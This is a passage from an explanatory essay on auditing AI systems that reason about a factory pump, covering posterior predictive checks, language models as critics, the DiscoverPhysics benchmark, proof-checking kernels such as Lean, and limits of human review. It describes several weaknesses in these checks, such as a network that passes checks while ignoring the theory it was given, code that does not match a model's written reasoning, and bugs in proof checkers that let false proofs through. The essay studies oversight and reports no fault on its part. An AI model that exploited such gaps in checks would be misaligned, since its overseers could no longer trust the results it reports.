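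p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫ P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | θ) p(θ|y) dθ

A p-value near 0 or 1 means the real data are unusual for this model in whatever respect T measures. Gelman and colleagues also recommend plotting the replicas next to the real data. In their example of death rates among insured people, the plot showed that the model fitted worst at older ages, which a single p-value would have hidden.

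### Three switches in twenty trials

The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* illustrates the method with 20 yes-or-no trials, whose outcomes are two 1s, five 0s, five 1s and eight 0s, in that order. A 2009 blog post, *is dataset come from binomial trials*, reproduces the data.

In the model, every trial has the same chance θ of a 1, regardless of the result of the previous trial. With a uniform prior on θ and seven 1s in 20 trials, the posterior is Beta(8, 14), with a mean of 0.36.

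If T is the number of 1s, 59% of replicas have at least seven, so the model passes this check. But the real sequence switches between 0 and 1 only three times, while the replicas average 8.4 switches. With T as the number of switches, p is 0.983, and only 2.9% of replicas have three or fewer. The model reproduces the average rate of 1s but not the runs in the real outcomes.

Nalborczyk, in *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking*, applies the same check to 90 appointments for a psychology study. The record switched between attended and missed appointments 28 times, compared with about 42 in the replicas, and only 0.7% of replicas had so few switches. This is probably because people missed appointments more often early in the morning, around lunch and late in the day. A system could predict the right number of pump stoppages per month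 but fail to predict that they cluster on cold mornings.

### What a pass or a failure covers

For the pump system, the auditor would draw a theory from the posterior and simulate a log from it. This also works if the system only answers questions. The auditor asks for the probabilities of the next log entry, draws an entry from them, adds it to the context and asks again. Simulating a thousand logs of 200 entries each would take 200,000 questions but no access to the network's internals.

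The check tests the theories, the scorer and the combiner together, so a fault in any of them can cause a failure. Suppose the real stoppages bunch together more than the simulated ones do. Perhaps nobody proposed a theory about cold starts, or the scorer gave such a theory too little weight, or the combiner averaged badly. If the auditor can simulate from each theory separately, and the cold-start theory reproduces the bunching by itself, the fault is probably in the scoring or the combining.

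A correct theory can fail a check against data if the system computes its predictions badly. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, ran such checks on probabilistic programs, which are statistical models written as code. For some kinds of model, the standard fitting algorithm failed even on the correct program, so the checks flagged that program as wrong.

Passing a predictive check means only that the data are "consistent with the model", as *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) puts it. Xu and colleagues point out that no predictive check can separate two programs that make the same predictions from different causes. The sensor theory and the bearing theory might imply the same pattern of stoppages, even though the chance of injury is 0.01 under one and 0.30 under the other. Their likelihoods would then be equal, and whether the factory restarts the pump would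 depend on the priors. To separate the theories, someone would have to do something for which they predict different results, such as replacing the bearing.

### Using the data twice

In the 20-trial example, the number of 1s could never have failed the check. The model's rate was estimated from the same outcomes, so whatever they were, about half the replicas or more would have had at least as many 1s. Fitting a model to the data generally makes its replicas more like the data. As a result, the p-values of correct models tend to cluster around 0.5 instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1, and those of wrong models are often less extreme than they should be. Statisticians call such a test *conservative*.

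A posterior predictive check can be much less sensitive to misfit than a classical test. Gelman and colleagues describe a model with 200 adjustable quantities and 250 data points. The squared errors around the best fit add up to 80, where a correct model would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A classical test would give a p-value of about 0.005. The posterior predictive version, which measures errors around every plausible setting of the 200 quantities, has a standard deviation of 30 and gives a p-value of about 0.16. They defend the milder result, arguing that a misfit of this size may not affect practical conclusions. That's reasonable for somebody estimating a quantity, but an auditor looking for faults would want the more sensitive test.

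One repair is to fit the model to part of the data and check it on the rest. In the textbook example, the first ten trials contain five 1s, and the last ten contain two 1s and one switch. A model fitted to the first ten gives a probability of 0.12 to two or fewer 1s in the last ten, so the number of 1s can now fail the check. The probability of one switch or fewer is 0.046, which is weaker evidence than the 0.029 from the full data because the check has only ten outcomes. The choice of split also matters, since fitting to a random half would break up the runs the check is meant to find.

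Calibrated predictive checks use all the data for both fitting and checking. The auditor simulates many complete datasets from the fitted model, repeats the fitting and checking on each, and ranks the p-value from the real data among those from the simulated datasets. A thousand simulated datasets require a thousand new fits, which may be impractical with Markov chain Monte Carlo but take little time with an amortized network.

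A *prior predictive check* simulates data from the prior before any fitting, so it doesn't use the observed data twice. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* explains that extreme simulated values can reveal a prior that is too strong, too weak or in the wrong place. The check can't show whether the scorer later weighted the theories correctly.

None of these repairs helps when the fault doesn't change the statistic being checked. In one group of Xu and colleagues' faulty programs, the formula connecting the inputs to the prediction was wrong, but the programs still reproduced the averages and spreads that the checks measured. The full set of checks caught only 26% of these programs.

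A model can also pass a predictive check by making vague predictions, because if its simulated logs vary enormously, their range will include almost any real log. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) automates tests of 17 properties that a good statistical model should have and applies them to 59 models. One of its recommendations is to check that the posterior is narrower than the prior, and a network that always returned the prior would fail this test.

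Situations missing from the data also go unchecked. A log of 200 restarts may include only one or two without the safety guard, which is too few to show the extra risk. A system that ignored the guard would then produce replicas that look just like the real log.

### Language models as critics

Choosing a good statistic takes knowledge of the subject and the model, and language models can supply some of it. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of a dataset and the code of a statistical model, and had it write 24 test statistics as Python functions. Ordinary code then computed each statistic on the real data and on replicas, and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. Without this adjustment, 24 independent tests at a threshold of 0.01 would raise at least one false alarm about 21% of the time.

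One experiment used synthetic radon measurements that depended on the floor of the house and the local uranium level, plus two irrelevant columns. The model under test left out the floor. Of 20 critiques, five passed the significance test, and four of these correctly identified the floor as the missing variable. A language model that received the data and predictions and simply wrote its opinion gave generic advice, and revisions based on it often added every available column.

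Li and colleagues also measured false alarms on models that were correct by construction, and the rate closely followed the chosen threshold. The generated statistics detected more real faults than the mean and variance did at every false-alarm rate. On real datasets, a language model used the critiques to revise human-written models, and the revised version predicted better by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. This figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues report the best of several revisions.

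GPT-4 Turbo wrote the statistics without access to the data or the predictions, so it sometimes missed obvious faults, such as a model that predicted negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. But it also couldn't choose a statistic based on the result, and that choice would have made the p-value meaningless.

Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of check on 200 faulty programs, all of which ran without errors:

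| Check | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program runs and returns sensible output | 0% | 0% |
| Rank tests | 5% | 5% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Accuracy on held-out data | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks, held-out accuracy and fitting diagnostics | 88% | 2% |

Rank tests did no better than chance because they check a program only against data it generated itself. The 88% is an upper bound, since the held-out score was compared with that of a known correct program. Without a known correct program, the combined checks found 62% to 78% of the faults, depending on how much effort went into finding a good rival model.

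These faults also occur in practice. Xu and colleagues had nine language models write programs from plain descriptions of common statistical tasks, and 15% to 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, depending on the model. They then gave the seven more capable models different kinds of feedback on 98 wrong programs. The models repaired 84% when given a description of the measured misfit, 71% when given a review by another language model, and 46% when given no feedback. When told that all the software tests had passed, they repaired 36%, fewer than with no feedback, because the tests were irrelevant to the fault.

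### When one network does everything

In a system of written theories, the same network might write the theory, simulate logs from it and judge whether they resemble the real log. Suppose that in the real log, the pump stopped after eight of ten cold starts and two of ten warm ones. Under the theory, the chance of stopping is 80% after a cold start and 20% after a warm one. Let T be the number of stoppages after cold starts minus the number after warm starts, which is 6 for the real log.

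| Source of the replicas | p-value under the theory | p-value under the reversed theory |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the theory | 0.63 | about 1 in 70 million |
| Network that ignores the theory | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The network in the second row, like the scorer that ignored its prompt, relies on what it learned about cold starts in training, so its replicas pass regardless of the theory. Code has no such background knowledge, so a wrong theory produces wrong replicas. If a language model has to generate the replicas, for instance because they include written entries, the auditor can still simulate from the reversed theory and require those replicas to fail the check.

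A network that leaves the bunching of stoppages out of its simulated logs may also miss it when comparing them with the real log. It's better for the network to propose statistics and for code to compute them, as in Li and colleagues' system. This works for text too, at least crudely, since a program can count how many entries contain "rough" or how often the night shift writes nothing.

A second network could act as judge, but networks trained on similar text may miss the same errors. If the same network writes the theory and translates it into code, someone still has to check that the code matches the theory.

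### Good predictions and correct explanations

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how often good predictions and correct explanations go together. They built 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as forces that reverse direction over time or invisible masses. A language model could place particles in a world, watch them move and revise its ideas for up to 16 rounds. It then submitted a written explanation of the law and a Python program that implemented it.

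The program's score was its error in predicting the paths of new particles. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the explanation from 0 to 1 using a rubric that people had written for each world. To pass, a submission needed an error below 10% of the natural variation in the paths and an explanation score of at least 0.9.

| Model | Explanation score | Prediction error (share of variation) | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
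|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Across all eleven models, better predictors tended to be better explainers, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, but this did not hold among the top models. GPT-5.5 had a fifth of Opus 4.7's prediction error, but its explanations were no better and it passed fewer worlds. After four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling, while its explanation score showed no significant improvement. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then adjusting the law's numbers.

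In one example from Wiemann and colleagues, the judge's grade is doubtful. Qwen3.5 described a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and its program predicted new particles almost perfectly. The judge gave the explanation 0.5 because it didn't mention the *fractional Laplacian*, the mathematical operator that defines this world. The judge also attributed an inverse-square force to the ordinary Laplacian, but in two dimensions that operator gives a force inversely proportional to distance. The fractional Laplacian with exponent one half gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Qwen3.5's fitted strength was 0.17, and an Opus 4.7 run calculated 0.159 for the same world. So Qwen3.5 probably had the right law and lacked only its technical name. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge is a weakness.

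A correct explanation can also come with bad predictions. In a world with an electric-style force, GPT-5.5 identified the right law in four of five runs, but its programs mishandled a particle heading straight for the center, and one program sent the particle far out of the scene. A predictive check would have rejected these theories because of a numerical fault in the code.

The explanation and the program can also differ in substance. Opus 4.7's own analysis attributed five of its 30 failed predictions on the public worlds mainly to code that didn't match the written reasoning. In one case, the text described the right kind of force, but the code fixed its strength at the wrong value. The fitting procedure compensated by changing another number, the rate at which the force fades with distance, from 0.5 to 0.275. Someone who saw only the explanation and the prediction score would not have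 known that the program was testing a different law.

The hardest worlds contained something missing from all the models' hypotheses. In one, ten invisible masses pulled on the particles, and neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 proposed them in any run. Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible masses could explain, which is the kind of mismatch a predictive check is meant to find, but it attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion and kept its theory.

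## Small trusted checkers for machine reasoning

In mathematics, people can rely on an answer from an opaque system without estimating how often the system is right, provided it also outputs a proof and a small program checks every step. Logicians call this requirement the *de Bruijn criterion*, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. The search for a proof can then be large and unreliable. Errors in the search waste time, but they can't make a correct checker accept a false theorem.

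### From Automath to Lean

From 1967, de Bruijn's group in Eindhoven developed Automath, a language for writing mathematics that a computer could verify. Its basic idea, as de Bruijn put it in *The design of Automath*, was that "whatever is said correctly, is correct". Automath had no built-in mathematical foundations, so users wrote the axioms and definitions they wanted into "books", and the computer checked only that every line followed the rules of the language.

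*Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) describes Automath as the first theorem prover that actually worked. Automath inspired the logic behind Coq (now Rocq), a *proof assistant*, or program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Lean, the proof assistant that AI systems used for the best-known proofs of 2026, has a similar logic.

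In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), Paulson describes the de Bruijn criterion as storing the complete low-level proof so that an independent program can check it later. Thomas Hales writes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) that this program should be short enough for a person to check by hand.

### One proof, from search to kernel

The entry *Lean (proof assistant)* on Kris Yotam's wiki includes a theorem small enough to follow in full: if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. In the pump example, p could be "the bearing is worn" and q could be "the voltage is low".

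Somebody or something first has to find a proof. A person can write one, an automatic procedure such as Lean's `grind` can search for one, or a language model can guess. The search has to deliver a *proof object*, which here can be as short as this:

fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩

This is a small program. It takes a proof of p and a proof of q, and returns the same two proofs in the opposite order. As *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains, Lean treats every statement as a *type*, like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. To check a proof, Lean's *kernel* works out the type of the program:

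1. The input is a proof of "p and q", so hp proves p and hq proves q.
2. A proof of q paired with a proof of p proves "q and p".
3. A program that turns any proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p" proves "if p and q, then q and p".
4. This matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the search had returned ⟨hp, hq⟩, step 2 would give "p and q", and the kernel would reject the proof because the result would not match the theorem. The kernel applies the same check whether a mathematician or a neural network wrote the line.

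### Kernel sizes and the LCF design

The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light has 396 lines of code, according to *Safe, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (2021), although another 2,753 lines extend the programming language it runs in. The same paper mentions a 600-line kernel for proofs about logical formulas. Lean's kernel has several thousand lines.

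HOL Light follows the LCF design, which Robin Milner's group in Edinburgh developed in the 1970s. In such a system, "theorem" is a protected data type. Only the kernel can create a theorem, by applying a rule of inference to axioms or earlier theorems, as Paulson (2025) describes in *50 years of proof assistants*. Users can write any code on top, but it has to call the kernel to get a theorem. Because the programming language enforces this restriction while the proof runs, the system doesn't need to store a proof object.

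Surveys disagree about whether LCF-style systems meet the de Bruijn criterion. *QED at Large* (2020) counts HOL Light and Isabelle among the systems that do, while *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) notes that HOL and Isabelle have a kernel but no proof objects. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer can check a proof object, which is a file, with their own program, but an LCF proof usually has to be rerun in the system it was written for.

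In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson argues that proof objects take up a lot of memory and don't make a system safer. HOL Light's kernel assumes very little. Code outside the kernel derives features such as recursive functions from a few axioms, and a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem. Logics that use proof objects tend to build such features into the kernel, which makes it more complicated.

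### The trusted base

Even a perfect proof depends on other things being right. Together these make up the *trusted base*.

| Part | Possible fault | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid step | False disproof of the Collatz conjecture, 2026 | Several independent kernels |
| Axioms | They contradict each other | Russell's paradox in Frege's logic, 1902 | Use only standard axioms, and list them |
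| Compiler and runtime | Compiled code doesn't do what its source defines | Lean's string-slicing bug, 2026 | Build the checkers with different compilers |
| Hardware | The processor miscalculates | Intel's Pentium division bug, 1994 | Rerun the check on another machine |
| Statement | The formal theorem differs from what people meant | Fermat's last theorem with zero allowed | Experts read the definitions |

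The most serious recent kernel fault became known in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was wrong.

The fault was that the kernel didn't check some unused parameters in one complicated kind of definition, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and the other developers had a fix ready one hour after the report.

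Other checkers should have caught the error but didn't. The independent kernel nanoda, written in a different programming language, did check the unused parameters, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Mario Carneiro's kernel, Lean4Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because he had ported that part of the code from it. Carneiro is also working on a proof that the kernel is correct. That work had already exposed one bug, according to *Lean4Lean* (2024), but it hadn't yet reached the part with this one.

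On August 1, de Moura reported several cases in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days earlier, Paulson had written that he knew of none. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one he found. So a second kernel adds protection, as long as its developers wrote it independently and users keep it up to date.

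De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that in October Lean added con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Lean's official kernel checks the proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. This is somewhat circular, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if this particular proof exploited it. Because a compiler bug could still affect con-leche, Breitner also used AI to translate it into another language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

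The runtime has had faults too. Lean has a shortcut that accepts the output of compiled code as a proof, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in compiled string handling, not in the kernel, to get a few lines accepted as a proof of the theorem.

### Formal proofs by AI in 2026

In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk describe people providing proofs and machines checking them. In 2026, AI systems also provided many of the proofs.

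Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean. No one could read all of that, but the theorem's statement is only two lines long, and the proof uses only three standard axioms and has passed two external checkers. A mathematician who reads the statement and runs the checkers doesn't need to know how Claude reasoned. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people rushed in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way, and that con-leche was one of the tools they used.

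Checking can still take a lot of computing power. An author at the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, ran out of memory while compiling the Fermat proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers won't scale to the largest planned libraries, which would have over a billion lines.

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts shows the difference formal proofs can make. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had been formalized. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two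 used.

That fits the case for checkers, but it's weak statistical evidence. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and a random error would have had a 55% chance of falling in a manuscript without Lean code. The way the kernel works is better evidence, because a sign error makes a step invalid and a correct kernel rejects invalid steps.

A Lean check covers only what the code proves. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, Xena Project found about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.) One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so a sign error elsewhere in the paper could go unnoticed. In December, OpenAI posted six papers that claim to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, together with a Lean proof of one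 counterexample. According to a separate build report, Lean accepted that proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also assert that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

The formal statement can also be subtly wrong. Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, for instance, Fermat's own argument would prove it, and the kernel would accept the proof.

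Long definitions make such mistakes harder to find. A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The Xena Project author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The author argues that the system's success in proving the statement is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

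*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, lists four questions to ask about any Lean code: whether it matches the claim in the text, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it. The site applied these questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove.

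### What a kernel can certify about the pump

A kernel can check probability calculations as easily as any other arithmetic. With the first scorer's numbers for the pump, the probability of a worn bearing is

(3/10 × 6/10) ÷ (5/10 × 2/10 + 3/10 × 6/10 + 2/10 × 1/10) = 3/5

Lean can prove this, and also that the resulting chance of injury is exactly 14/75, above the factory's limit of 1/10. If a network combined the theories badly and returned 0.06, no valid proof would support that answer.

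With the second scorer's numbers, the chance of injury is 11/190, which is below the limit, and Lean can prove that too. The two theorems don't contradict each other because they assume different likelihoods. A kernel would certify both the decision to keep the pump off and the decision to restart it.

A more general theorem is more useful. With the same priors and chances of injury, the kernel can confirm that the chance of injury is above the limit whenever the log is possible under the bearing theory and fits that theory at least as well as it fits each of the other two. This holds for any likelihoods that satisfy the condition, so a mechanic can judge the condition without estimating the likelihoods. An AI system could search for theorems like this, which reduce a decision to one question that people can argue about, though the mechanic still has to answer it.

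### Checking a sum that is too long to write out

Most of the work in computing a real likelihood is summing over all the possibilities a theory leaves open. For some logical models, a program can compute this sum and prove that the result is correct.

Suppose a bearing is worn with probability 0.3, the voltage is low with probability 0.2, the two are independent, and either one stops the pump. One could list all four combinations and add up the three in which the pump stops. A *model counter* instead looks for a way to split the formula into parts. "Worn or low voltage" is the same as "worn, or else sound with low voltage". These two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add. The condition of the bearing and the voltage are independent, so within the second case the probabilities multiply:

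0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

With many facts, nobody can list all the combinations, but the split formula may still be short. *Certified model counting* requires the counter to prove that the split formula is equivalent to the original and that the cases exclude each other. A small checker then confirms the proof and redoes the arithmetic, so bugs in the counter don't put the result at risk. Randal Bryant, Wojciech Nawrocki, Jeremy Avigad and Marijn Heule built such a system in 2023, including a checker they proved correct in Lean.

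Sometimes no short split formula exists. NP problems involve deciding whether a solution exists, when any proposed solution is easy to check, and #P (pronounced "sharp P") problems involve counting such solutions. In 1996, Dan Roth proved that exact inference in networks of linked probabilities is #P-hard, so a fast general method for it would let us solve every #P problem quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Even a rough approximation is hard to compute in the worst case.

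Proofs of a count can also be very long. One correct solution is enough to prove that a problem has a solution, but a proof that there are exactly 1,048,577 solutions also has to show that no other candidate is a solution. In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to avoid such long proofs. The checker asks the prover a series of random questions and almost certainly catches a wrong count. This makes checking easier, but inference is as hard as before because the prover still has to do the counting.

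### Bounds from both sides

If an exact sum is infeasible to compute, bounds may be enough. *Bidirectional Monte Carlo*, which Roger Grosse, Zoubin Ghahramani and Ryan Adams introduced in 2015, estimates the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data after summing over everything the theory does not specify.

The forward half starts with random settings from the prior and moves them gradually towards settings that explain the data. It produces an estimate Z that equals the true value p(D) on average. A number that can't be negative is rarely much larger than its average, so

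P(log Z ≥ log p(D) + b) ≤ e^(−b)

For example, the estimate exceeds the true log-likelihood by 3 nats or more at most 5% of the time, so the forward half gives a lower bound that holds with high probability. The estimate can be far too low, though, if the program never finds the settings that explain the data.

The reverse half starts from a setting drawn from the exact posterior and moves back towards the prior. It estimates 1 ÷ p(D), which gives an upper bound in the same way. If the two bounds are −120.3 and −119.9, the log-likelihood is very probably between them, or at most slightly outside.

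Exact posterior draws are usually unavailable, but the wear value that generated a simulated log is an exact draw from the posterior for that log, as in simulation-based calibration. For a real log that value is unknown, so only the lower bound is available. Lower bounds can't settle which theory fits better. If the bounds are −100 for the sensor theory and −102 for the bearing theory, the bearing theory may still have the higher likelihood.

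The method is therefore most useful for testing a scorer. Developers could write the bearing theory as a program, simulate logs from it, and compare the scorer's log-likelihoods with the two bounds. An error of 2.2 nats between theories was enough to reverse the decision about the pump, so the bounds must be much closer together than that. This test covers only the program, which must supply a probability for every log entry.

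### A likelihood is a premise

The claim that, under the bearing theory, an entry such as "sounded rough again this morning" has probability 0.6 is about pumps and the people who write their logs. No axiom of mathematics implies it. Someone can enter it in Lean as an assumption, and although the kernel can't determine whether it is true, Lean will list it among the things a conclusion depends on. This makes it easier to audit than a number encoded in a network's weights, because a mechanic can find the assumption and object to it.

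Cryptography can also prove that a particular network produced a given answer. The developer first publishes a short code that commits them to the network's parameters without revealing them. For any later answer, the developer can then supply a proof that this exact network, given this exact input, returned 0.6. Checking the proof is much faster than running the network. Producing it is slow, but now feasible for language models. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model that each took under 15 minutes to produce.

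Such a proof would stop a factory from secretly replacing the first scorer with the second because the second permits more restarts. It wouldn't show which scorer is right, because both would have valid proofs, and so would a scorer that ignored the theory and returned 0.6 for everything.

These systems have a trusted base too. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a bug their AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, which produces proofs that a program ran correctly. The library accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a dishonest prover could forge proofs of certain equations. The developers have fixed the bug, which was in the library, not the underlying proof system.

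### Reviewing the world model separately

The *guaranteed safe AI* programme addresses the problem of empirical premises with a three-part design, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier does not have to prove that the world model is true. People can review and test the model separately, before the AI acts.

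"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much assurance they give. An opaque trained simulator ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics rank higher still.

Separating the world model does help, because a written model stays fixed. Engineers can examine its 0.30 chance of injury once, test the model against past restarts, and reuse it for thousands of decisions. A scorer returns a new number for every log, and nobody can review them all in time. If an accident happens, engineers can look for the faulty assumption in the world model's file. In fields with well-tested equations, such as aircraft motion, this could support fairly strong guarantees.

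Andrew Dickson made the main objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs apply to models of the world, and Dickson doubted that anybody would soon have models and measurements detailed enough to rule out the harms people worry about most. The missing safety guard on the pump shows how this could cause problems even on a small scale. If the world model leaves out the guard, the verifier correctly proves that the modeled risk is below the factory's limit, although the actual risk is above it. Reviewers were supposed to catch this, but they would have to notice something that isn't in the file.

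Mathematical definitions are easier to review than world models. If the definition of an exceptional group were wrong, the proof of the classification would probably have failed somewhere, so Axiom's success is evidence for the definitions. But a proof about a pump can succeed even if the model omits a guard, and only observations of real pumps could reveal the omission. Larger world models also take far more labor to review.

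One remedy is to require a proof under several world models from separate teams, so that the guard is overlooked only if every team forgets it. The factory then has to decide which models count. If every submitted model can block a restart, a single absurd one will keep all the pumps off. If only credible models count, someone has to judge how well each one fits the log, which is again a judgment of likelihood.

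## Can people review thousands of interacting statements?

Even with a formal proof, people still have to review the world model that the proof assumes. This is manageable for three theories about a pump, but a Scientist AI's account of a whole factory might contain 10,000 statements. Reviewers would have to judge whether each statement is true, whether the statements are consistent with each other, and what they imply together.

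The truth of each statement is the easiest of these to judge. Checking 10,000 statements at one minute each takes 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, and the time grows in proportion to the number of statements.

Checking how the statements fit together takes far longer than reading each one. Ten thousand statements form 49,995,000 pairs, which would take about 95 years to read without a break at one minute per pair. Checking every pair would still miss some contradictions. For example, "every worn bearing vibrates", "this bearing is worn" and "this bearing doesn't vibrate" can't all be true, although any two of them can. Checking every group of three as well would mean reading about 167 billion groups.

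A computer can help if somebody translates the statements into logic. Deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true is *NP-complete* in general, and no known method is always fast. Programs called SAT solvers can still handle many very large sets because real problems often have structure they can exploit, but they can't check whether the translation is right.

### True statements that reverse each other

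Joint implications are the hardest to judge, because one true statement can cancel the effect of another. Suppose a pump has a 0.2 chance of a worn bearing and, independently, a 0.1 chance of a loose fan cover. It sounds rough if either is present, and not otherwise. As before, the chance of injury is 0.30 with a worn bearing and 0.017 with a sound one, and the factory forbids a restart above 0.10. The log entries arrive one at a time:

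| Latest log entry | Chance of a worn bearing | Chance of injury | Restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.07 | Yes |
| The pump sounded rough | 0.71 | 0.22 | No |
| The fan cover was loose on Monday | 0.20 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Somebody tightened it before the pump sounded rough | 1.00 | 0.30 | No |

(The third row assumes that the cover was still loose when the pump made the noise.)

Statisticians call the change in the third row *explaining away*. A loose cover fully accounts for the noise, so the noise is no longer evidence about the bearing. All three entries are true. The entry about the cover doesn't mention the bearing, and without the noise it would have no effect on the decision. Somebody who checked every statement in the log except that one could still reach the wrong decision.

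### Experiments with readable models

People don't necessarily catch more errors when they can see how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

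People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature formula as a black box, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

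Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimates before they saw the formula, and in the fourth when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. A factory could use both remedies by having mechanics write down their own estimates first and by flagging unusual pumps.

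The participants were online workers with no special knowledge of apartments. The researchers did benefit from a readable formula, because they used its weights to design the misleading apartment. So a readable model can help someone who has time to look for its weak points, even if it doesn't help someone judging one case after another.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people can use explanations of different lengths. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien. They then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether one would still be right if a single fact about the alien changed.

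Each extra line added about one second to response time, and each new concept added about six. Surprisingly, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of defining it once and then using its name. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, but the type of question did. People made the most mistakes on what-if questions, which are closest to what an auditor needs to ask.

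The longest lists in the length experiment had ten lines. If the rate of one second per line held for 10,000 lines, each question would take nearly three hours, and nobody knows whether people would stay as accurate.

### Finding the wrong step in AI reasoning

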